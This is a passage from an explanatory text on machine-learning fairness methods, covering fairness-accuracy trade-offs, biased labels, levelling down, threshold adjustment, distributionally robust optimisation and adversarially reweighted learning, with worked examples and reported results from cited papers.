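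The method also depends on the label more than a parity method does, because the label determines which people the adversaries compare. This is a problem when decisions change outcomes. If a hospital successfully treats the women it considers most at risk, its records will show that they stayed well. An adversary trained on those records would push the encoder to give these women the same representations as men who were never in danger. Zhao and colleagues suggest matching people by the outcome they would have had without treatment, but nobody can observe that outcome directly for people who were treated.

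## Is the accuracy loss seen in practice unavoidable, and which groups bear it?

Zhao and Gordon's theorem shows that some mistakes are unavoidable under demographic parity, but these account for almost none of the accuracy that their network lost when the adversary had the most weight. The rest could come from the training method or from the labels used to measure accuracy. Researchers compare many models at different levels of fairness to find out how much of a loss is avoidable.

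### Drawing a fairness-accuracy curve

Most fairness methods have a weight that sets how strongly they act. Researchers train a model at each of several weights, measure its accuracy and fairness gap on test data, and plot one against the other. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, drew their comparison curves by training 20 networks from scratch. Each minimised L + A × Δ, where L is the ordinary prediction loss, Δ is the gap between the two groups' average scores, and the weight A rose from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

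One model dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as fair, and strictly better on one of the two. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) uses this definition and calls the set of models that no other model dominates the Pareto front. One method dominates another if it is more accurate at every fairness gap a developer might accept. If the two methods' curves of accuracy against fairness gap cross, the better method depends on which gap the developer accepts.

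Dominance rules out very few models. Zhao and Gordon's most heavily weighted adversary reduced accuracy far more than a lighter one, with almost no further gain in parity. But neither model dominates the other, because the more accurate one had a slightly larger parity gap.

A coin toss gives a useful benchmark for fairness methods. The network in the original loan example has a parity gap of 15 points and is right about 74.5% of applicants, while refusing everyone gives no gap and 55% accuracy. A lender who tosses a coin for each applicant to decide whether to follow the network or refuse gets a gap of 7.5 points and an accuracy of about 65%. A fairness method with the same gap is useful only if it is more accurate than this.

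The usual curve shows overall accuracy, which hides how the loss falls on each group. It also treats the test labels as correct.

### When the labels are wrong

Suppose 100 Blues and 100 Greens apply for loans, and 50 people in each group have sound finances and would repay. The lender's staff wrongly recorded 30 of the 50 sound Greens as defaulters, effectively at random. A network trained on these records, given each person's finances and group, learns that a Green with sound finances has only a 40% chance of being recorded as repaying. It makes the fewest errors on the records by refusing every Green.

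| | Ordinary network | Fair network |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 50 Blues, no Greens | 50 Blues, 50 Greens |
| Parity gap | 50 points | 0 |
| Accuracy on the recorded labels | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on the true labels | 75% | 100% |

Fairness appears to cost 5 points of accuracy, when it really gains 25.

Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl proved in 2019 that, under certain assumptions about the bias, ordinary training with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the best predictor from labels like these. In the example, the staff's mistakes were random, so the 20 sound Greens who kept their positive label are a fair sample of all 50, and the true positive rate on the records is the real one. That rate is zero for Greens under the ordinary network and 100% under the fair one. Equalised odds would not work here, because on the records the fair network seems to have a false positive rate of 37.5%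 for Greens (30 of 80) and zero for Blues.

Experiments have produced the same reversal. *How to be fair?* (2024) describes 2019 work by Wick, Panda and Tristan, in which models trained on biased labels scored better on a fair test set as they became fairer. *ABCFair* (2024) found the same pattern in SchoolPerformance, a dataset that has both a biased and an unbiased label for each person. As fairness increased, accuracy fell on the biased labels but rose on the unbiased ones, and the methods that looked best on the usual fairness-accuracy curve did worse on the unbiased labels. This is only one dataset, but if the result holds elsewhere, many published rankings of fairness methods are unreliable.

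Fairness does not always improve accuracy on the true labels. In a simulation in *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a fair decision policy scored lower than an unfair one on the biased labels and about the same on the true ones. The fair policy discriminated much less, but it still fell short of the best possible fair policy.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that there are always ideal data distributions on which the best accuracy and the best fairness can be achieved together. The same classifier can show a trade-off on the available data and none on the ideal data. However, the proof does not show that actual loan applicants follow an ideal distribution.

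The lender cannot settle this from the loan records either. If the staff had made no mistakes and only 20 of the 50 Greens with sound finances would repay, the dataset would be identical, but the fair network would make 30 bad loans. To tell the two cases apart, the lender would need evidence from outside the data, such as an audit of how staff recorded late payments.

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) describe a fictitious fair world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. Base rates are then equal, and the usual fairness criteria no longer conflict. They say assuming such a world is justified if real differences in base rates come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection.

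These two causes affect a lender's accuracy differently. If staff misrecorded repayments, correcting for the errors makes the lender's predictions more accurate. If past discrimination left Greens poorer and so less able to repay, the labels are accurate even though the situation is unjust, and a network that ignores the difference in ability to repay will approve more loans that fail. There may still be good reasons to approve those loans, but doing so won't make the predictions more accurate. Some differences in base rates, such as the much higher rate of breast cancer in women, don't come from discrimination at all.

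The argument also holds only if the fairness constraint can correct the bias. If the staff had mostly misrecorded Greens with part-time jobs, the surviving positive labels would no longer be a fair sample. *How to be fair?* shows that when the bias is instead in who enters the dataset, the parity gap measured on the data does not approach the true gap even with unlimited data. A possible remedy, based on one of the models in the 2019 experiments, is to calculate the fairness penalty on a separate, representative sample. The sample needs no labels if the penalty is for parity.

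### Vision networks that got worse for both groups

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy within each group. They trained networks to detect 13 features, such as glasses, grey hair and smiling, in the same celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, with sex as the protected attribute. They compared networks trained with each fairness method to matching networks trained without it. The table shows the change from ordinary to fair training, averaged over the 13 features.

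| Method | Accuracy, better-served group | Accuracy, worse-served group | Gap in true positive rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 93.66% → 93.15% | 89.52% → 88.08% | 15.20 → 18.87 |
| Reweighting | 93.66% → 93.35% | 89.52% → 89.06% | 15.20 → 7.67 |
| Separate outputs for each sex | 93.66% → 93.04% | 89.52% → 88.93% | 15.20 → 9.56 |
| Penalty on the gap | 94.46% → 94.42% | 90.14% → 87.86% | 12.54 → 3.77 |
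| FairMixup (a penalty on blended images) | 93.85% → 90.42% | 91.44% → 86.36% | 7.97 → 3.58 |

All five methods lowered accuracy for both groups. Zietlow and colleagues say the better-served group generally lost more, but in this table that is true only of separate outputs, and the difference was tiny. The penalty lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for the worse-served group and by almost nothing for the other.

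The pattern differs for true positive rates, where the better-served group did lose more under the penalty. Its rate fell from 73.9% to 56.1%, while the other group's fell from 61.3% to 52.3%. Separate outputs raised the true positive rate in both groups even though accuracy fell, because they caught more true cases but also raised more false alarms. Whether a method has levelled down can therefore depend on which errors matter.

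Zietlow and colleagues explain the losses by splitting each group's error into label noise N, bias B (the error that remains because the model cannot fit the pattern) and variance V (the extra error from having learned on one particular sample). The fairness gap between groups A and B is then

|N_A + B_A + V_A − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|.

A simple model fits its training data imperfectly, so most of the gap between groups comes from noise and bias, which a developer can see and balance during training. A large vision network fits its training photographs almost perfectly, so noise and bias nearly vanish. The remaining gap is about |V_A − V_B|, the difference in variance between groups A and B, and it appears only on new photographs. Shrinking it without harming anyone requires making the network generalise better for the worse-served group. Making the network worse for everyone is an easier way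 to close the gap, because random guesses and constant answers satisfy equalised odds perfectly.

They address this by making the training data more varied. They use a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images, to turn each photograph into a vector. The software picks a few similar photographs with the same label, chooses a random point between their vectors, and turns that point into a new image, which keeps the label. An adaptive version tests the model on held-out data after each training step and makes new images for whichever group the model does worst on.

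When the groups were men and women, the adaptive version raised the worse-served group's accuracy only from 90.14% to 90.36%, and it widened the gap in true positive rates from 12.5 points to 14.3. It helped more in a separate test with 32 features and four groups, one for each combination of sex and label. There, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the gap in true positive rates fell from 22.0 points to 12.3, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. New images without the adaptive targeting raised the worst group's accuracy only to 61.8%, so nearly all of its gain came from targeting the group that was doing worst.

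Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error in the group where it performs worst instead of by the difference between groups. They also recommend collecting more data from the worst-performing group where possible.

### Is equality worth having if neither group gains?

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to levelling down on principle. (Russell also worked on the vision experiments.) Most fairness measures record only the difference between groups, so a model that fails everyone equally gets a perfect score. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "strict egalitarianism by default", since developers commit to it just by choosing one of these measures.

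If a cancer screening programme had the penalised network's true positive rates, it would miss 178 more of every 1,000 patients with cancer in the better-served group and 90 more of every 1,000 in the other. The gap between the groups would shrink by almost 9 percentage points, but both would be worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues would prefer to set a minimum acceptable rate for every group and improve the results of any group below it. A minimum true positive rate also needs a limit on false positives, because a programme could meet any minimum by flagging everyone.

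Derek Parfit called the general form of this complaint the levelling-down objection, and egalitarian philosophers have answered it. Larry Temkin rejects its assumption that a change cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He argues that there is something bad about a world where the wicked flourish and the good suffer, even if nobody would gain from changing it, and inequality may be bad in the same way.

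A more practical reply is that people have an interest in being treated as equals. A welfare office that wrongly investigates one nationality twice as often as another insults the people it singles out, and they may reasonably want that to stop even if the office becomes less accurate overall. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that stigma and unequal concern are real harms, but they object that researchers who report levelled-down results rarely measure these harms or argue that equality outweighs the losses.

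The replies show that equality can matter even when neither group gains, but not that it matters more than a missed cancer. They are most persuasive for public decisions that express how an institution regards people, and least persuasive for diagnosis, where patients mainly need the right answer. The objection is much weaker where places are limited. If a university admits a fixed number of students, every place that one group loses goes to someone in another.

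### Penalties with nothing to act on

*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports a problem with networks that fit their training data too well. One of the penalties it tests is α|L₁ − L₀|, where L₁ and L₀ are the average losses in the two groups. If a network has memorised its training examples, both losses are close to zero, and so are the penalty and its gradient. Raising α therefore doesn't help much.

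This problem affects every criterion that a perfect predictor meets, including equal accuracy, equal opportunity and equalised odds. It also affects an adversary that receives the network's output and the true label. If the output always matches the label in training, it adds no information about the group beyond the label, even though error rates may differ widely between groups on new data. A parity penalty remains nonzero when base rates differ, because perfect predictions then violate parity.

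Using chest X-rays, Cherepanova and colleagues tested penalties meant to equalise AUROC between men and women. They tried calculating the penalty on the training images and on held-out images. The gaps below are averages over five conditions.

| | Training images | About 45,000 held-out images | 234 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal-loss penalty, training images | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
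| Equalised odds penalty, training images | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Equal-loss penalty, held-out images | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalised odds penalty, held-out images | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |

They conclude that penalties can make a network less fair, and that a penalty on held-out images fails because the network overfits to those too. The evidence that penalties reduce fairness is weak, because 234 images, divided by sex and then by disease, are too few to measure these gaps reliably. On the larger set, the penalties changed the gap by at most 0.003, which is good evidence that they achieved very little, though there was little unfairness there to remove.

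Their face-recognition experiments are more convincing. Ordinary networks recognised men more accurately than women, so the researchers required a wider separation between different women's faces during training. The accuracy gap fell from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people seen in training, but it grew from 4.2 points to 8.1 on photographs of new people, and women's accuracy there fell from 90.7% to 85.7%. Worst-group training also overfitted in these experiments.

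Reducing one gap can also widen another. The equal-loss penalty reduced the gap between men and women in how well consolidation, a sign of fluid or other material filling the lungs, was detected, but the differences between age groups grew.

### Results that depend on the split

Fairness gaps are also hard to measure. If a network has a true positive rate of 80% and the test data contain 1,000 qualified Blues but only 50 qualified Greens, the standard error of the measured rate is 1.3 points for Blues and 5.7 for Greens. The measured gap could easily change by 6 points from one random test set to the next, even if the network stays the same.

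In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020) measured this scatter on nine datasets. They tried three ways of debiasing a random forest (a collection of decision trees), one that reweighted the training data and two that changed the finished predictions. They split each dataset into training and test data in 100 different ways. On most of the datasets, a method made the model fairer on some splits and less fair on others. On four of the nine, no method reached full fairness on new data. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was usually about ten times that in accuracy.

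They also derived a formula for the uncertainty. If a developer puts a weight of λ on prediction loss and 1 − λ on a fairness penalty, the penalty adds

(1 − λ)² Σ k²σ²/π

to the variance of the measured total, summed over the groups. (A further term depends on how the two losses vary together.) Here π is a group's share of the population, σ² is the variance of the outcome that the penalty compares, and k is how strongly the penalty responds to that group's average. Halving a group's share doubles its contribution, and a heavier fairness weight also adds variance.

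The experiments suggest that fair training produces less stable models, but the formula doesn't show this, because it describes only the sampling noise in measurements of one fixed model. Partial debiasing, which moves the weights or predictions only part of the way, gave fairer results on new data than full debiasing in 12 of 27 combinations of dataset and method.

Neural networks, unlike the models above, add randomness of their own. For *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021), Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 networks on census records and on images of digits with coloured backgrounds. Almost every method gave different results with different random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The adversarial design of Madras and colleagues varied least, which agrees with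 the later *FFB* benchmark. But Reddy and colleagues used only three seeds per setting, so they could measure the variation only roughly.

### Where the comparisons stand

In an early benchmark, Reddy and colleagues often found the adversarial methods of Madras and colleagues or of Zhao, Coston and colleagues slightly ahead of a method that splits the representation into sensitive and other parts, but no method was best on every measure. They picked the best setting for each measure on the test data, which makes every method look better than it should. *FFB*, the 2023 benchmark, found that "not all widely used fairness datasets stably exhibit fairness issues" (quoted in Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*). On datasets that don't, a method has no reliable gap to reduce.

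Kliachkin and colleagues compared penalties with hard constraints. A penalty adds the gap between groups to the loss at a fixed weight, whereas a constraint limits the gap. An augmented Lagrangian method can enforce that limit by raising the weight for as long as the gap is too large. They predicted income for 17,917 people in Oklahoma and limited the difference in loss between white and non-white people. Each result is an average over ten runs on test data.

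| | Parity gap | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.6 points | 20.9% |
| Penalty | 18.2 points | 21.1% |
| Constraint, smoothed Lagrangian | 16.6 points | 22.3% |
| Constraint, plain Lagrangian | 11.6 points | 24.4% |

None of these is better than another on both errors and the gap, since every reduction in the gap came with more errors. The penalty and the constraints both targeted other gaps, so the change in parity was a side effect. The plain Lagrangian method more than tripled the difference between the groups in how often its decisions proved correct, from 0.061 to 0.221 on the paper's scale. In a second experiment with five groups, the penalty and the constraints performed about equally well. Constraints are more practical in that a developer can state the acceptable gap directly instead of finding a penalty's weight by trial and error. None of the algorithms is guaranteed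 to solve the problem for a neural network.

Training a new model for each point on the trade-off curve takes a lot of computation, so recent methods let the developer adjust the trade-off after training. The method of Han and colleagues (2025) trains two sets of weights together, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness. The final network has weights (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂, and the developer can change α for each use. Each training batch uses a random α between 0 and 1, which also sets the weight of the fairness penalty, so each mixture is trained for its own trade-off. The curves mostly matched those of separately trained networks. Training took 36% longer on average than training one ordinary network, which is far less time than training 20.

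Adjusting thresholds is simpler still. FairBayes, a method from 2024, estimates each person's probability of a positive label and then uses a different cut-off for each group. For demographic parity, the cut-offs are

½ + t/(2p₁) and ½ − t/(2p₀),

where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population, and the software increases t until the gap is small enough. With two equally large groups and t = 0.1, the cut-offs are 60% and 40%. A smaller group gets a larger adjustment because each changed decision has more effect on its approval rate. If the probabilities are exactly right, no other rule is more accurate at the same parity gap.

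Estimated probabilities contain errors, so a better representation can still help. Sakata and Fukuchi keep the FairBayes cut-offs but train the representation to suit them, moving people whose decisions depend on the fairness limit closer to the fairest cut-off. They summarise each curve of accuracy against parity gap by the area it covers, measured from a point with low accuracy and a large gap, so a larger area is better.

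| | CelebA (faces) | UTKFace (faces) | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO, retrained for each setting | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| FairBiNN, retrained for each setting | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| YOTO, one adjustable network | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| FairBayes, thresholds only | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Sakata and Fukuchi | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Adjusting thresholds alone beat all three training methods on Adult and ranked in the middle on the other datasets. It also produced fewer poor models across the range of settings. The new method did better than threshold adjustment on every dataset, although the difference on Adult was smaller than the variation between runs.

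Adversarial methods have not shown a general advantage over these simpler ones. In Zietlow and colleagues' experiments, the adversary widened the gap in true positive rates by 3.7 points, while the penalty narrowed it by 8.8, and both lowered accuracy for the worse-served group. In one of Cherepanova and colleagues' face-recognition experiments, an adversary that disguised men's faces as women's cut the accuracy gap from 4.6 points to 1.8, but men's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.7% and women's from 89.5% to 85.9%. Deliberately labelling half the men's training photographs with the wrong man's identity left a smaller gap, 1.3 points, with men's accuracy at 90%. This comparison counts against the adversarial technique, though the design was unusual in altering only one sex's representations.

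The newest comparisons, by Kliachkin and colleagues and by Sakata and Fukuchi, do not settle the question because neither included an adversary. Setting a separate decision threshold for each group is the easiest place to start, but it requires knowing the protected attribute when each decision is made, and the law may forbid using it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex. Changing thresholds also leaves the representation unchanged, so it does not help a developer who shares that representation with other firms.

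## How does optimising for the worst case protect a group?

Separate thresholds change the decisions of a finished network. DRO acts earlier, by changing how much each error counts in training. The developer chooses a set 𝒬 of distributions that the network might meet, and training looks for

min over θ, max over Q in 𝒬: E_Q[ℓ(θ; (x, y))].

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call 𝒬 the ambiguity set and describe it as a family of distributions consistent with the available information. If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution P, the problem is ordinary ERM. In most of the methods below, every distribution in 𝒬 reweights the training examples, so the inner maximum is the current network's highest loss under any weighting allowed by 𝒬.

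Adversarial debiasing also solves a min-max problem, but its maximum is over networks that predict the protected attribute. DRO does not train the encoder to hide that attribute. A network trained with DRO may even encode it more clearly if doing so lowers the loss of the group with the highest loss. DRO alone therefore doesn't help a company that wants to sell representations free of the attribute, though some methods combine it with an adversary that predicts the attribute.

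Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, connect the aim to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off group as well off as possible. Under this rule, nothing is gained by harming the better-off group unless the worst-off group benefits, but even a small benefit can justify a large harm. For example, if the average loss is 0.2 for Blues and 1.0 for Greens, a loss of 0.9 for both groups counts as an improvement, although the Blues' loss rises by seven times as much as the Greens' falls.

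### Groups that nobody has recorded

Hashimoto and colleagues considered services such as speech recognition, where the developer rarely knows which group a user belongs to. Their method needs only a lower bound α on the smallest group's share of users.

Let w be an example's weight under Q relative to its weight in the training distribution. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared distance of w from 1:

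D(Q‖P) = E_P[(w − 1)²].

The chi-squared ball of radius r contains every distribution Q whose chi-squared divergence from P is at most r. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that if r = (1/α − 1)², the worst-case loss over the ball is at least as high as the average loss of any minority group with a share of α or more. A developer who reduces the worst-case loss to 0.5 therefore knows that no such group has an average loss above 0.5, even without knowing who belongs to these groups.

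Putting all the weight on a group with share α multiplies each example's weight by a factor w of at most 1/α. For a minority, w − 1 then lies between −1 and 1/α − 1, so its square is at most (1/α − 1)². The group's distribution is therefore inside the ball, and the maximum loss over the ball is at least the group's loss.

For a group with a 10% share, the formula gives a radius of 81, but a radius of 9 is enough for any group of this size. If the group is completely separate from everyone else, w is 10 for a tenth of the examples and 0 for the rest, so the divergence is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. Overlap with other groups can only lower this. The divergence is the average of w² minus 1, and because w averages 1 and never exceeds 10, the average of w² is at most 10. At a radius of 81, the worst case can put all the weight on one in every 82 examples.

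### Where the weight goes

A conservative worst-case guarantee can make training focus less on the group it is meant to protect. Suppose 100 people use a service. Ten belong to a minority and have a loss of 1.0 each. Of the other 90, five have a loss of 2.0 each and 85 have a loss of 0.1 each.

| Training objective | Value | Weight on the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss (ERM) | 0.29 | 10% |
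| Average over the worst tenth | 1.50 | 50% |
| Chi-squared ball, radius 9 | 1.67 | 33% |
| Chi-squared ball, radius 81 | 2.00 | 0% |

The objective in the second row is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst α share of examples. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the worst group's loss never exceeds CVaR, and that CVaR never exceeds the worst-case loss over the chi-squared ball with Hashimoto and colleagues' radius. Here all three DRO values are above the minority's loss of 1.0. But at a radius of 81, training would at first give weight to only five members of the majority.

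The bound is tight when losses differ much more between groups than within them, and loose when a well-served group includes a few people with very high losses. The people DRO concentrates on may then not match any group that has suffered discrimination. Hashimoto and colleagues recognise this problem and call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions.

In practice, a developer doesn't have to search through distributions. The worst-case loss over the ball equals the smallest value, over all thresholds η, of

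√(1 + r) × √E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²] + η,

where (ℓ − η)₊ is the part of an example's loss above η, or zero if there is none. The developer can fix η and train the network to minimise the average of (ℓ − η)₊². Examples with losses below η have no effect, and the others count in proportion to their excess. With η = 0.5, an example with a loss of 1.5 counts five times as much as one with a loss of 0.7, and one with a loss of 0.4 does not count at all.

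DRO is usually a compromise between minimising the average loss and minimising the worst group's loss. In a simulation with a 10% minority, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) compared DRO with ERM and with a method that directly minimised the worst group's loss. ERM had the best average loss and the worst minority loss. DRO fell between the other two on both measures, and compared with ERM, it lowered the minority's loss by more than it raised the average.

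### When badly served users leave

A service that retrains on its own users' data can make a small disadvantage grow. Users with high losses leave, so the next training set contains fewer people like them, and the next model serves the remaining ones worse. Hashimoto and colleagues model this with

users next round = users now × ν(R) + b,

where R is the group's average loss, ν(R) is the share of its users who stay, and b is the number of newcomers.

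In their simplest example, the model is a single number θ. One group wants it to be −1 and the other wants 1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from θ to their preferred number. When the groups are equal in size, ERM gives θ = 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If the share of users who stay each round is e^(−R), where R is their loss, about 37% stay.

This balance is fair but unstable. Hashimoto and colleagues measure how strongly the groups' losses respond to a change in the groups' shares, and show that disturbances grow when this number exceeds a threshold that depends on how readily users leave. Here the number is 4 and the threshold is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4, so any disturbance grows. If one group reaches 51% of the users, ERM moves θ by 0.02 towards it. That group's loss falls to 0.96 and 38% of its users stay, while the other group's loss rises to 1.04 and 35% stay. The larger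 group starts the next round with 51.1% of the users, and its lead keeps growing by about a tenth each round while it is small. Eventually θ approaches the number that the larger group wants, and the other group's loss approaches 4, at which fewer than 2% of its users stay each round.

Minimising the worst group's loss gives θ = 0 whatever the groups' shares, so the loop never starts. In a simulated classification task that began with equal accuracy for two groups, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) lost accuracy on one of them after about 300 rounds in most runs, while distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) kept its accuracy at about 80%. Even when the minority made up 1% of the data, DRO classified 75% of its members correctly.

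Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems on people. They used 366,361 tweets labelled as African-American English or Standard American English to train five simple language models with ERM and five with DRO, varying the share of African-American English from 10% to 90%. Each of 1,000 online workers then retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with help from one of the systems, rated the experience from 1 to 5, and said whether they would use the system again.

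The researchers put these answers into their model of user numbers and simulated repeated rounds. With DRO, median satisfaction among users of the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share who would stay rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for users of Standard American English. Comments from the workers suggested that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words. But the workers were retyping other people's tweets, and nobody left a service, so the experiment is better evidence about the quality of the suggestions than about the feedback loop.

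### Reweighting whole groups

For classification, there is a more basic objection to letting the worst case weight examples one by one. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, considered a loss of 1 for every mistake and 0 for every correct answer. The worst case then simply moves weight from correct answers to mistakes. With an ordinary error rate of e, the worst-case error rate over a chi-squared ball is

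e + √(r e(1 − e)),

up to a maximum of 100%. At a radius of 9, error rates of 2% and 5% become 44% and 70%, and anything from 10% upwards becomes 100%. The model with the lower ordinary error rate always has the lower worst-case rate too, until both reach 100%. Minimising the worst case therefore leads to the same choice as minimising ordinary errors.

Networks train on smoother losses, so DRO can still produce a different network. But Hu and colleagues showed that for binary classification, any point where DRO training settles is also a point where ERM could settle with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. They think this does more harm than good, because it makes the network sensitive to outliers without making it reliably robust to a new population. They recommend restricting the population changes that DRO considers.

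Group DRO applies such a restriction when the developer knows each training example's group. Every distribution in 𝒬 is a mixture of the groups, so the worst case can raise the weight of a whole group but cannot pick out the mistakes inside it. If L_g is the average loss in group g and q_g its weight in the mixture, the loss under that mixture is

Σ q_g L_g, with every q_g ≥ 0 and Σ q_g = 1.

This is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Putting all the weight on the group with the largest loss reaches that limit, so the worst mixture is always a single group (or any mixture of groups that tie for worst). The training problem becomes

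min over θ, max over g: L_g(θ).

A group's size no longer affects the objective, because L_g is an average within the group. The original loan network misclassifies 24% of Blues and 27% of Greens, so every mixture of the two has an error rate between these figures, and the worst mixture is all Greens. The choice of groups also determines which errors training concentrates on. If the lender also splits the groups by label, the worst groups are the Blues and Greens who would default. The network misclassifies 30% of each, compared with 20% of the applicants who would repay, so training would concentrate on wrongly approved loans instead of on Greens.

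### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues update the network and the group weights in turn:

1. Give each of the m groups the same starting weight, 1/m.
2. Pick a group at random, pick a training example from it, and calculate the loss ℓ.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is here a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Change the network's parameters by an ordinary gradient step, multiplied by the group's new weight, and return to step 2.

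*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) updates all the group weights at once, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, equal starting weights and a step size of 1. Multiplying each weight by the exponential of its group's loss gives 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 and 0.5 × e^1.0 = 1.36, which rescale to about 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would reach 0.83 after another update and 0.98 after five in total. In practice, the extra weight usually lowers that group's loss, and weight shifts to another group once that group's loss is the highest.

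An earlier algorithm trained only on whichever group had the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their algorithm makes gradual updates instead, which also allowed them to prove convergence. For convex losses, the expected distance from the best possible worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The proof does not cover neural networks. Their algorithm takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training and needs group labels only during training. In large networks that memorise their training examples, it has the same difficulty as fairness penalties.

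Choosing fixed weights in advance, as Amsterdam did for its welfare model, cannot always give the same solution as DRO. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that some set of fixed weights does, but finding those weights means solving the DRO problem first. For other losses, there may be no such weights. Suppose a developer can choose between three models, whose losses in two groups are 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 0.6 and 0.6. The third has the lowest worst-group loss. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted loss is always 0.6, while at least one of the other two has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so a developer who minimises the weighted loss never chooses the third.

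Group DRO can conflict with differential privacy. Private training methods limit how far any one person's data can change the model, whereas group DRO increases the influence of people in the worst group. If a group makes up 10% of the data and has a weight of 0.5, each member's gradient counts five times as much as under ordinary training, and the privacy limit may cancel this increase. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) describes a method that instead puts more members of the worst group into each training batch and adjusts each group's limit to keep the privacy guarantee the same. In the paper's experiments, this gave higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods without lowering overall accuracy.

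Even with correct group labels, the training examples may not represent a group well. Konti and colleagues therefore also let the inputs within each group shift. Their algorithm alters every training example to raise its loss, with a penalty for moving the example too far, and then updates the group weights and the network.

### A second network that chooses the weights

Between weighting single examples and weighting known groups lies a third possibility, which is to let a network look for groups with high losses. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train a second network alongside the main one. They call it an adversary, but it does not predict the protected attribute. It receives a person's features and label and produces a number f between 0 and 1, which sets the weight of that person's loss:

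λᵢ = 1 + n fᵢ / Σ fⱼ,

where n is the number of examples. The weighting network learns to raise the total weighted loss, and the main network learns to lower it. The 1 in the formula ensures that nobody's loss disappears from training, while the division by the sum stops the weighting network from raising the loss simply by making every weight larger. If four people have f values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their weights are 4 for the first and 1.33 for each of the others.

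The weighting network is deliberately simple, and a linear one worked best in the experiments. It can raise the weight of a region of the data, such as people in certain occupations who have the positive label, but it cannot pick out isolated errors. Lahoti and colleagues call the errors it can find "computationally identifiable". The network can find a group that nobody has labelled by using features that correlate with the protected attribute, the same features that make deleting that attribute pointless.

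The table compares overall and worst-group AUROC on the Adult, LSAC (law school admissions) and COMPAS datasets. None of the methods used group labels in training or tuning.

| | Adult, overall / worst group | LSAC, overall / worst group | COMPAS, overall / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.898 / 0.867 | 0.813 / 0.790 | 0.748 / 0.674 |
| DRO, tuned as Hashimoto and colleagues propose | 0.874 / 0.843 | 0.662 / 0.638 | 0.619 / 0.572 |
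| DRO, tuned for overall AUROC | 0.899 / 0.869 | 0.709 / 0.683 | 0.699 / 0.616 |
| Adversarially reweighted learning | 0.907 / 0.881 | 0.823 / 0.798 | 0.743 / 0.658 |

The new method improved both figures on Adult and LSAC. For the smallest group in Adult, AUROC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. The new method also beat one that had everyone's group label and weighted people by the inverse of their group's share. The worst-group figures were 0.881 against 0.876 on Adult and 0.798 against 0.772 on LSAC. On COMPAS, the new method did worse than the weighting method and slightly worse than ordinary training.

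Lahoti and colleagues link the COMPAS result to noisy labels and to groups that are hard to identify. A linear model predicted race from the features and label with accuracy 0.90 on Adult and 0.94 on LSAC, but only 0.61 on COMPAS. The first two figures probably exaggerate the difference, because most people in those datasets are white and always guessing white would also score well. The method cannot protect a group if the features and labels carry no information about who belongs to it.

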